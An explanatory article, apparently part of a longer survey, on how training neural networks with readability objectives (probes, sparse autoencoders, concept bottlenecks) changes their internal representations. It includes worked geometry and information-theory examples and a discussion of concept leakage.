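# What training a neural network to be readable does to its internal representations

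## What is a decodability objective?

A decodability objective is any term or constraint that developers add to a neural network's training to make its internal states easier to read. Ordinary training scores a network only on its answers, not on whether a person can understand the thousands or millions of intermediate numbers it computes. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning, and people usually wait until training is finished to work out what they stand for. A decodability objective moves part of that work into training by giving the network a better score when a person or a simple program can read something specific from its internal states.

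Training a network to be readable might only expose information that it would have held anyway, or it might change how the network works. Which of these happens affects whether findings from the readable network also hold for networks that weren't trained this way.

### The parts of a network

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained several versions of a network that takes a knee X-ray and grades the severity of arthritis on a short scale. Radiologists had also scored each X-ray on ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

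Each layer of the network takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for an X-ray is that layer's representation of the X-ray, and the numbers in it are activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For the knee network, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade. At each step, the training program computes the gradient (how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the loss) and changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The loss doesn't include bone spurs, so if the network detects them, it does so because they help predict the grade.

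To find out whether it does, a researcher can fit a probe, which is a small classifier. She collects one layer's representations of a few thousand X-rays and the radiologists' spur labels, then trains the probe to predict the label from the representation. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

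Often, no single activation rises only for bone spurs. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a representation stores more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, so a network with many more features than that must use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features then overlap, and a single neuron might respond both to bone spurs and to surgical pins. The survey presents this as a hypothesis, since neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise in networks that have enough dimensions for all their features.

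A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, smaller model that takes a representation *h*, rewrites it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *h* from *z*. In its standard form it minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where *D* is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. Nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for. With luck, one entry of *z* turns out to be active on X-rays with spurs and on few others.

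A circuit is a small subset of the network's parts that can reproduce one behaviour on its own, such as raising the grade when a spur is visible. It describes how the network produces that behaviour, whereas probes and SAEs describe what a layer holds.

### The loss and its weight

Most decodability objectives have the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + w \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{readability}}(\theta)$$

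θ stands for all the network's weights, and the readability loss is small when some reader succeeds. For the knee network, one could attach a linear classifier for spurs to, say, the tenth layer, use its error as the readability loss, and train the classifier and network together.

The number *w* sets how much the readability loss counts relative to the task loss. When the two losses conflict, training settles where their weighted gradients cancel, and at that point a further small cut in the readability loss would raise the task loss by *w* times as much. Setting *w* to zero gives the control model, which is trained the same way on the same data but without a decodability objective. Koh and colleagues write λ for this weight. As λ goes to zero, their network becomes a standard one. As λ goes to infinity, training amounts to learning the clinical signs first, without regard to the grade,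 and then fitting a grade predictor on top. They chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for identifying birds. A value of *w* means little outside its own set-up because it depends on the units of both losses and on how many concepts the sum runs over. It also matters much less when the losses don't conflict, as may happen in a network with enough spare capacity to satisfy both.

The readability term directly trains only the layers that produce the classifier's input. If the classifier is attached to the tenth layer, the term's gradient updates the weights of layers one to ten. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) makes this point about its own extra classifiers, whose loss depends on the early layers' weights as well as on the classifiers' own. The layers above the tenth receive changed inputs, but only the task loss trains them to respond to the change. An objective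 can therefore change the lower half of a network while the upper half continues to make no use of what the objective added.

Some objectives have no *w* at all, because they are hard constraints. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which almost all weights are exactly zero. As Barez and colleagues explain the procedure, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and sets the others to zero, with a limit that tightens as training goes on. In symbols, training minimises the task loss subject to a budget *k* on the number of nonzero weights:

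$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta\|_0 \le k$$

The budget serves the same purpose as *w* does elsewhere. The method uses a budget instead of an added loss because a count of nonzero weights is flat almost everywhere, so it would provide no gradient to follow.

### Four families, by what they reward

The most direct objective specifies some content and penalizes a layer when that content can't be predicted from it. The spur classifier does this. So does RECAP, from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which attaches linear heads (small extra output layers) to a language model and trains them along with it to predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether particular words occurred recently. In both cases the classifier sits on a side branch, and no later layer takes its prediction as input. Koh and colleagues point out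 that overruling such a prediction therefore leaves the model's answer unchanged. Their concept bottleneck shrinks one layer to exactly one neuron per concept and trains each neuron to match its concept, so the X-ray can affect the grade only through the ten predicted signs. A radiologist who overrules the predicted bone spur then changes an input to the grade. A bottleneck thus combines a hard constraint with an added loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this design to a language model called Steerling-8B. The model has a concept layer just before the output, trained on a library of over 33,000 concepts, and a remainder for what the concepts miss.

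Another family of objectives rewards a network for having representations that are easy to reconstruct. *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* reports an experiment on a very small, four-layer language model, with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) placed before and after every block and an SAE term added to the ordinary prediction loss. This term favors representations that can be rebuilt from a few dictionary entries, but no human chooses what those entries mean. The intermediate code can also be a sentence, as in a natural-language autoencoder, where one model describes an activation in words and another tries to recover the activation from the description.

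Sparsity and modularity objectives constrain a network's structure without specifying what its parts should represent. Some limit how many weights are nonzero or how many earlier words a language model can draw on at once, while others penalise connections between groups of neurons. The hope is that a person can follow the simpler connections, but the objective doesn't measure whether anyone can.

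The remaining family applies to language models that write out their reasoning, usually called chain-of-thought, before they answer. These objectives make the text readable by rewarding the model when a human or machine reader can follow the steps. The general formula still applies, with a reward in place of the loss and the sign reversed. But a clear, plausible explanation can have little or nothing to do with the computation that produced the answer, a concern that Madsen and colleagues raise about chain-of-thought.

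*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts much of the same work by five design principles: functional transparency, concept alignment, representational decomposability, explicit modularization and latent sparsity induction. None of the five covers legible reasoning text. The paper counts a method as intrinsic only if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer. The side-branch spur classifier doesn't meet that standard, but it is still a decodability objective because it alters the network's weights. With such a classifier, content can become readable without affecting the answer, a problem that the paper's criterion sets aside.

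### Readers that leave the network alone

All four families differ from a reader that researchers fit to a finished, frozen network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave linear probes their name and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without influencing what they measure. In code the guarantee comes down to one instruction, which stops the gradient at the boundary between probe and network. The probe's coefficients change during fitting and the network's weights cannot. Delete that instruction, and the same classifier on the same layer with the same labels becomes a decodability objective. With φ for the reader's parameters and *h* for the representation, the contrast is

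$$\min_{\phi} \mathcal{L}_{\text{readability}}(h, \phi) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \min_{\theta, \phi} \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{readability}}(h(\theta), \phi)$$

On the left *h* is fixed data. On the right it depends on θ, and training can move it.

The version without the barrier is older. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2015) introduced "companion" objectives at each hidden layer, each with its own classifier, and training minimised the sum of these objectives and the output loss. The aims included transparency and countering the way gradients fade as they pass back through a deep network. The classifiers predicted the task's own labels, so they pushed every layer toward the final answer. Dingeto places RECAP in this lineage but notes that its heads instead predict outside content that the designer wants to keep readable. The 2020 concept bottleneck likewise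 revived the older idea of predicting human-named attributes first and then predicting the label from them.

Removing the barrier makes decodability harder to measure. A head and a network that train together can adapt to each other, so the head's accuracy is poor evidence that the content has become readable in general. Dingeto therefore measures decodability only with new probes fitted after training.

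### Present, decodable, used

Even a fresh probe tests only whether information is decodable, which is different from whether it is present or whether the network uses it. Information about the spur, for example, is present in a representation if knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the spur at all. It is decodable if a reader of a specified kind can recover it to a specified accuracy. It is used if changing it changes what the network does next. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines the three formally and proves that presence does not imply decodability and that decodability does not imply use. To show that information can be present but not decodable, it gives the example of a representation that holds only the square of a quantity. A reader can recover the quantity's size but not its sign, so no reader can get the error below a strict enough limit, even though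 the representation carries information about the quantity.

More often the information is all there, but the reader is too weak to extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file, printed as digits and letters. The bytes contain more information, but a person can recognise the lion only from the photograph. The layers of a network differ in a similar way. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer beneath it, which is its only source. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted probes to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error in naming the pictured object fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 per cent at the first block they measured to 31 per cent at the last. Ordinary training had made the information easier to read, even though the loss had no readability term.

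Information can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it, and this gap is the more likely of the two to mislead. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, gives the example of a rat in a maze whose brain encodes the texture of the walls in a readable format, although texture doesn't help it find the food. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested a similar case in language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Then they probed for tense on other sentences. For their simplest network, the probe scored 82.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 for the same network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would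 score 50. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a companion experiment on the full training data, the same network's probe score fell from about 84 per cent to 60 when it started with random vectors instead.

Testing whether a network uses information requires changing its representation. Researchers delete the information, or overwrite it with the corresponding part from another input, and see whether the output changes. The results can disagree sharply with those of probes. In the language model studied in *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was most decodable at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect on the output and began to have one only near layer 36. The study tested one model on conversations it had generated itself, so these layer numbers may not hold more generally. *Causality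 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Overwriting some parts of the middle layers flipped the count, although probes could read little there. Even when deleting information changes nothing, the network may still rely on it, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may keep a second copy.

### What can happen to the network

With these distinctions it is possible to say what a decodability objective might do, always by comparison with the control model.

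- Re-encoding: the control model also holds the information, and the objective puts it into an easier form.
- Added storage: the network keeps information that the control model discards.
- Changed computation: the network gets from input to output by different steps.
- Unused content: a probe can read the information, but it has little or no effect on the output.

These outcomes apply to particular pieces of information, so one network can show several of them. Suppose the classifier on the knee network's tenth layer must predict both whether there is a spur and which side of the joint it is on. In the control model, the presence of a spur can be recovered from that layer only by a complicated nonlinear reader. After training with the objective, a linear probe can recover it, which is re-encoding. The control model has dropped the side by the tenth layer because the grade doesn't depend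 on it. The model trained with the objective keeps the side in that layer, which is added storage. The side is also unused content, because no later layer uses it and overwriting it doesn't change the grade. If the control model judged severity mainly from the width of the joint gap, the later layers of the model trained with the objective may start to rely on the spur signal because it is now easy to read, which would be changed computation.

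For a single fact at a single layer, re-encoding and added storage are mutually exclusive, because the control model either holds the fact there or doesn't. In both cases, the trained model may or may not use the fact. A linear probe alone can't distinguish re-encoding from added storage, because it can fail on the control model whether the fact is missing or present but not linearly readable. Dingeto's language model shows that readable information can have little effect on behaviour. Fresh probes read the chosen words from it much more reliably than from the control model, yet overwriting the layer that held them changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003.

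## How could such an objective change a network, and how would one tell?

The rule that no layer can hold more about the input than the layer beneath it is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. For any property *Y* of the input *x*,

$$I(h_{10};Y) \le I(h_9;Y) \le \dots \le I(x;Y)$$

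Dingeto observed this limit in experiments that attached heads to a language model's state partway through texts built from templates. In every run, the heads failed to decode any fact that came later in the text.

The inequality allows training for readability to add information to a layer, because it compares layers within one network, not the same layer in two networks. If the control model for knees discards the side of the joint before the tenth layer, a readability loss at that layer can still train another network's lower layers to keep it. The inequality also doesn't account for the form that information takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from it, so the two have the same mutual information with whatever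 the message is about. But only the plain text helps a reader who can't break the code.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a chosen family of predictors, *V*, such as all logistic classifiers (linear classifiers that output a probability). Each predictor *f* in the family takes a representation *h* and gives a probability for every possible value of *Y*. The usable information, which they call predictive *V*-information, is

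$$I_V(h \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid h), \qquad H_V(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](Y)\right]$$

The term *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *h*) is the lowest average log loss a predictor in the family can reach given *h*. The term with ∅ is the lowest it can reach without any input. Their difference measures how much *h* helps this family predict *Y*. It can't be negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore *h*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

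The data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information, fails for usable information when the family of predictors is smaller. For example, decrypting a message increases the information a human reader can use. Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve with depth for the same reason.

Re-encoding raises the usable information at a layer above the control model's, even though the fact was fully present in both models. Added storage also raises the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a reader can extract from one variable beyond what another already provides. Applied to the trained model's layer, conditional on the control model's, it would measure how much usable information the objective added for that reader.

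### A worked example with two bits

Let *a* and *b* be independent coin flips, and suppose the task needs both *a* and *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the two bits differ. There are four possible inputs, so the layer has to place four points. Suppose the layer has two dimensions and every point must lie within distance 1 of the centre. Without a limit like this, a network could widen the gaps between points by scaling up its activations.

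A natural solution puts the points on the corners of a square, at (±1/√2, ±1/√2), with *a* on the horizontal axis and *a* XOR *b* on the vertical. A straight line can then separate the two values of *a*, and another the two values of *a* XOR *b*, each with a half-gap of 0.707. The half-gap is the distance from the best dividing line to the nearest point.

The position also fixes *b* exactly, because anyone who knows *a* and *a* XOR *b* can work out *b*. But the two inputs with *b* = 0 sit on opposite corners, and so do the two with *b* = 1. Both pairs average to the centre of the square. For a logistic probe with all coefficients at zero, the gradient is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it vanishes. The logistic loss is convex, which means that no other coefficients do better. The best loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, the same as guessing. The layer holds one full bit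 about *b*, and a logistic reader can use none of it. (A line that cuts off one corner still classifies three of the four inputs correctly, so accuracy would give a rosier picture than the loss.)

If a readability loss on *b* is added and the layer has a spare dimension, training can use the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes this operation as a twist of the plane. With values coded as +1 and −1, the product equals *b* up to a sign. At the same maximum length, the points can form a regular tetrahedron with coordinates (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3. The half-gap is then 1/√3, or 0.577, for all three values.

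With no spare dimension, each of the three values can be separated by a line only if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Otherwise the four points have two crossing diagonals, and no line can separate one diagonal from the other. Among flat arrangements, an equilateral triangle with the fourth point at its centre makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The centre is 0.5 from each side, so the half-gap is 0.25 for all three values.

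These gaps affect how often a reader makes errors when there is noise. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which a reader with its threshold midway between the groups gets *a* wrong when every coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Arrangement | Half-gap for *a* | Half-gap for *a* XOR *b* | Half-gap for *b* | *a* misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.707 | 0.707 | not separable | 0.23% |
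| Tetrahedron | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.0% |
| Triangle and centre | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 11.9% |

All three arrangements hold the same information, but making *b* readable in the plane makes errors on *a* about fifty times as frequent. Making information decodable uses space in the representation even when the objective adds no information. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so making one extra bit readable should carry almost no penalty, though Dingeto measured a penalty that grew when there were many designated words.

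A less obvious drawback of the tetrahedron is that a linear reader trained on some conditions can fail on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of test as part of its assessment of a representation. Suppose a reader learns *a* only from inputs where *a* XOR *b* is 1. On the remaining inputs, it works perfectly with the square but does no better than chance with the regular tetrahedron. In its training examples, *a* and *b* determine each other, so with the tetrahedron the reader relies equally on the axes for *a* and *b*, which cancel on the remaining inputs. A flatter tetrahedron would keep some of the ability to generalise but have a smaller gap for *b*. Re-encoding alone can therefore affect how well later layers handle new combinations.

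Ordinary learning can make a variable less readable. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two macaques as the animals learned that the XOR of a colour and a shape predicted a reward. Early on, linear decoders could read the colour, the shape and the XOR. By the last stage of learning, decoding had fallen for colour and shape but not for the XOR. The researchers also trained small artificial networks with a penalty on activity, and these too ended up mostly selective for the XOR. A readability loss on colour would work against this kind of decline in colour decoding.

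### Many networks reach the same loss

Many different networks can reach the same task loss, so a network trained with a decodability objective and one trained without it may compute the answer differently even if their losses match.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of best solutions for a very simple case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Its hidden state is *h* = *W*₁*x* and its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

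$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x = W_2 W_1 x$$

so one can rotate or stretch the hidden states at will, provided that the output weights undo the change. To make the point, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden states of a set of items into the shape of an elephant, with the output still optimal.

Mixing by *Q* makes no difference to a linear probe with unrestricted coefficients, which can undo *Q* too. Another freedom in their solution matters more for decodability. The hidden layer can drop parts of the input that the task doesn't need, or keep them while the output weights cancel them, and the loss is the same either way. In a linear version of the knee network, a readability loss could therefore make the hidden layer encode the side of the joint without changing the loss on the grade.

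The exact solution covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear one. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted digit for every training image to stay the same throughout.

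When several networks have equal loss, something else must determine which one training reaches. In the linear case, choosing the network with the smallest total weights removes unneeded inputs from the hidden layer and fixes how similar the hidden states are to one another. Choosing for robustness to noise in the weights has the same effect, but choosing for low error on new data or robustness to noise in the input does not. A readability loss is another criterion for choosing among these networks, and good test accuracy is no evidence that it left the choice unchanged.

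Two animals can also perform a task equally well while their brains represent it differently. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that were equally accurate at a task in which each picture signalled whether to repeat their last choice or switch. Soon after a picture appeared, one monkey's prefrontal neurons mainly grouped the pictures by shape, and the other's by the rule they stood for. This difference led the researchers to reanalyse the monkeys' reaction times, which also differed. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that two language models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks.

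### Theory of auxiliary tasks

A classifier on a side branch adds an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network learns alongside its main one. Much of the theory of such tasks comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict future reward and extra predictions help it form useful features.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a result that bears directly on room. Put the targets in a matrix Ψ, with one row for each situation and one column for each auxiliary task, and let Φ hold the network's *d* features for each situation. Linear heads *W* then minimise

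$$\|\Phi W - \Psi\|^2$$

If the network can produce arbitrary features, the best ones span the top *d* left singular vectors of Ψ, with each situation weighted by its frequency. These are the *d* patterns that account for the most variation across all the targets together. Targets that share a pattern can share a dimension, and if there are more patterns than dimensions, the features leave out the weakest patterns.

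In the two-bit example, the optimum changes abruptly with the weight on the objective. Suppose that squared error on *a* and on *a* XOR *b* has weight 1 and squared error on *b* has weight *w*. The three targets are uncorrelated and share only two dimensions, so for any *w* below 1 the optimum is the original square, and *b* stays unreadable. For any *w* above 1, *b* gets a full dimension and the task loses the equivalent of one of its two values. At exactly 1, the square and the triangle tie, because the square accounts for all the variation in two values and none in the third, while the triangle accounts for two thirds of the variation in each. So in a full layer, a weak objective might do nothing and a slightly stronger one might do a lot of damage. A logistic loss makes the tradeoff less severe, since on the triangle it can approach zero for all three values if the coefficients are free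 to grow.

How a network learns its targets also matters. Agents often learn by temporal-difference methods, which adjust each prediction toward the agent's own prediction one step later. Le Lan and colleagues show that this generally produces different features from training on the observed totals of future reward. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse the limit of very many heads with fixed random weights. Even with no reward to predict, the features line up with the main patterns in how one state of the environment leads to another. They also shrink toward zero, which random reward targets can prevent. But when Lyle and Rowland trained the heads as well, as decodability objectives do, the features no longer followed the predicted course. Their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to decodability objectives, but it gives a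 reason to doubt that the targets alone determine what a network will represent.

An extra loss can even change performance when it leaves the best solution exactly where it was. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a network that learns from noisy labels, with a main and an auxiliary output that read the same hidden neurons. One set of weights is perfect for both outputs. Training never settles on it completely, because the noise keeps the weights jittering around it. For a linear network with a small learning rate and output weights of equal size, the error on the main task relative to training without the auxiliary task is

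$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{main}}}{\epsilon_0} = 1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the auxiliary loss and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of output weights. The best β is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any nonzero correlation. The error then falls by at most 17 per cent. At β = 1 the benefit is gone, and beyond that the auxiliary task does harm. If a readability loss improves a network's accuracy, then, the named concepts needn't be the reason. The extra labels may simply have averaged out some noise.

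Representations can also become decodable without an objective that rewards it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that a system that optimally solves enough classification tasks about the same underlying variables must represent those variables in a linearly decodable form. "Enough" means at least as many tasks as variables, with decision boundaries that point in sufficiently different directions. A decodability objective may therefore change a model with broad ordinary training less than a model trained on one narrow task.

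### Telling the outcomes apart

The obvious way to look for re-encoding is to fit a stronger, nonlinear probe to the control model. On the square, a probe that can multiply the two coordinates recovers *b* perfectly, which proves that the control model contains it. A failed probe is weaker evidence that a fact is missing, because the probe may still be too weak or may have had too few examples. Xu and colleagues show that a larger family of predictors can never do worse in principle, but that it needs more data for a reliable estimate and can overfit. A successful probe can also mislead, because a powerful one may do most of the computation needed to identify the fact. For example, a big enough classifier could find bone spurs in a raw X-ray, although the image has not been processed to identify them.

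Researchers need to train fresh probes on the trained model because a lower training loss doesn't guarantee that information has become easier to decode. In one of Dingeto's failures, with 512 designated words, a simple head reduced its training loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which was nearly always right. Fresh probes showed that nothing had become decodable. Giving the rare positive cases more weight in the loss fixed the problem. Training fresh probes the same way on both models can show that the objective made a fact easier to read, but not whether it did so by re-encoding or by added storage.

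Blocking the readability loss's gradient before it reaches the network turns the head back into an ordinary probe and helps identify what caused a gain in readability. If the gain disappears, it came from that gradient and not from some other difference between the training runs. Blocking the gradient from only some layers is more informative. If it reaches layers six to ten of the knee network but not layers one to five, and spurs still become readable at layer ten, then by the data-processing inequality the lower five layers must have passed the information up without being directly trained to do so. This test does not show whether the control model would also have kept the information as far as layer ten.

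None of this shows that the network uses the information, which can only be tested by editing its internal state. If overwriting the spur signal changes the grade in the trained model but the matching edit does nothing in the control model, that is good evidence that training changed the computation. However, a clean edit is hard to make. On the square, nobody can change *b* without also changing *a* or *a* XOR *b*. On the tetrahedron, one can flip the third coordinate alone, but the result is a point that no input produces, and the later layers were never trained to handle it. Madsen and colleagues therefore count an intervention as valid only if training covered the states it creates. Edits can also contradict what observation suggests. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports attention patterns that predicted which rule a model would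 follow, but removing the patterns showed that they could suppress that rule.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on artificial tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. Models with perfect accuracy on familiar inputs followed different rules on new ones. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two networks as having similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. To apply this to the knee networks, one could erase the spurs from an X-ray, or narrow the joint gap, and compare how the two predicted grades change.

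There is some evidence that mechanisms found on familiar inputs are informative about unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tests this on five tasks by checking whether a language model still uses the mechanism that produced its correct answers on familiar inputs. Similarity between two networks is harder to interpret because, as *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) points out, similarity measured on one set of inputs may not hold on others. A difference between two networks is also ambiguous, since two control models with different random starting weights may also differ. To attribute a difference to the objective, researchers need several networks trained with it and several without, and the gap between the groups has to exceed the spread within each.

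## Does predicting named concepts make a network use them?

A concept bottleneck should be the design most likely to make a network use its concepts, because the network's answer depends only on the concept neurons. But a neuron trained to predict bone spurs can also carry other information in its exact value, which later layers can use. Researchers call this "leakage" and disagree about whether it is always harmful.

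### Training and editing a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder *g* turns the X-ray *x* into concept predictions, and a label predictor *f* turns those into the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

- Independent: *g* learns to predict the concepts from X-rays, while *f* learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own concept scores. The two parts first work together at test time.
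- Sequential: *g* learns in the same way, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn at once, by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

Joint training is the only method in which the gradient of the task loss reaches the encoder, so the task can directly change what the concept neurons encode.

To intervene on a concept, a person replaces the encoder's number with the true value, and *f* recomputes the answer. This is simple for knees because the neurons use the radiologists' scale. For birds, each neuron outputs an unbounded score (a logit), which a sigmoid function converts to a probability, and no finite score gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the score with the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

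The knee dataset had 36,369 X-rays labelled with ten concepts, and the bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee figures below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird figures are the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
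| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept classifier on a side branch | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, and reduced accuracy on the bird task by a few points. It also made the concepts easier to read. The knee concepts had an average error of about 0.53 in the bottleneck, against 0.68 for the best linear probe on the standard network. For the bird concepts, the error rate was 3 per cent in the bottleneck and 9 per cent for the probe.

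The probe results alone don't show whether the network re-encoded information it already had or stored more, but for the birds re-encoding is more likely. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species already has, in principle, the information it needs to predict all 112 attributes.

Interventions worked well on the knee data, where correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, as expected, since its predictor had learned from true scores. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Its predictor had evidently learned to use other information in the concept neurons.

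### What else the neurons carry

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by shrinking the knee bottleneck to a single concept. If the remaining neuron held only its concept, the model should do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. That predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, trained with the λ that Koh and colleagues had chosen, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not far from the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

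*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that the problem persists even when the encoder is trained without any knowledge of the task, so joint training is not the only cause. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a sequential bottleneck to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the right answer to both concept questions was always "no". The concepts therefore couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones, yet the predictor scored 69 per cent instead of the expected 50.

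This happens because the encoder outputs a degree of confidence that depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and some digits lie nearer to that boundary than others. The score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86 per cent accuracy.

One obvious remedy is to pass on hard concepts (zeros and ones) instead of these soft scores. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the parity test and got 67.3 per cent accuracy with soft scores and 50.5 per cent with hard ones. But hard concepts also discard genuine uncertainty. On an artificial dataset where it mattered whether the concept was ambiguous, accuracy with hard concepts was only 51.9 per cent. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most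 of the loss by running the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, thresholding each prediction, and averaging the results. Accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent on the artificial dataset and was still only 50.2 per cent on parity.

Hard concepts don't guarantee a tight bottleneck either when there are many of them, because enough yes-or-no answers locate an image fairly precisely, whatever the questions are. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept with no human meaning. One hard concept of this kind gave 55.8 per cent accuracy on parity, and a hundred gave 78.3 per cent. With soft scores, the hundred gave 92.4 per cent.

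Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts, scoring each pixel of a photograph by its influence on the model's output. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. Both independent and joint models showed this, so pressure from the task can't be the whole reason. The species-wide labels may be another, because any feature that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. The maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept test, though, and the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

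### Measuring leakage

Write *c*ᵢ for the true value of a concept and *ĉ*ᵢ for what its neuron holds. Task leakage occurs when the neuron is more informative about the answer than the concept is, and interconcept leakage when it is more informative about another concept than the true concept is:

$$I(\hat c_i; Y) > I(c_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

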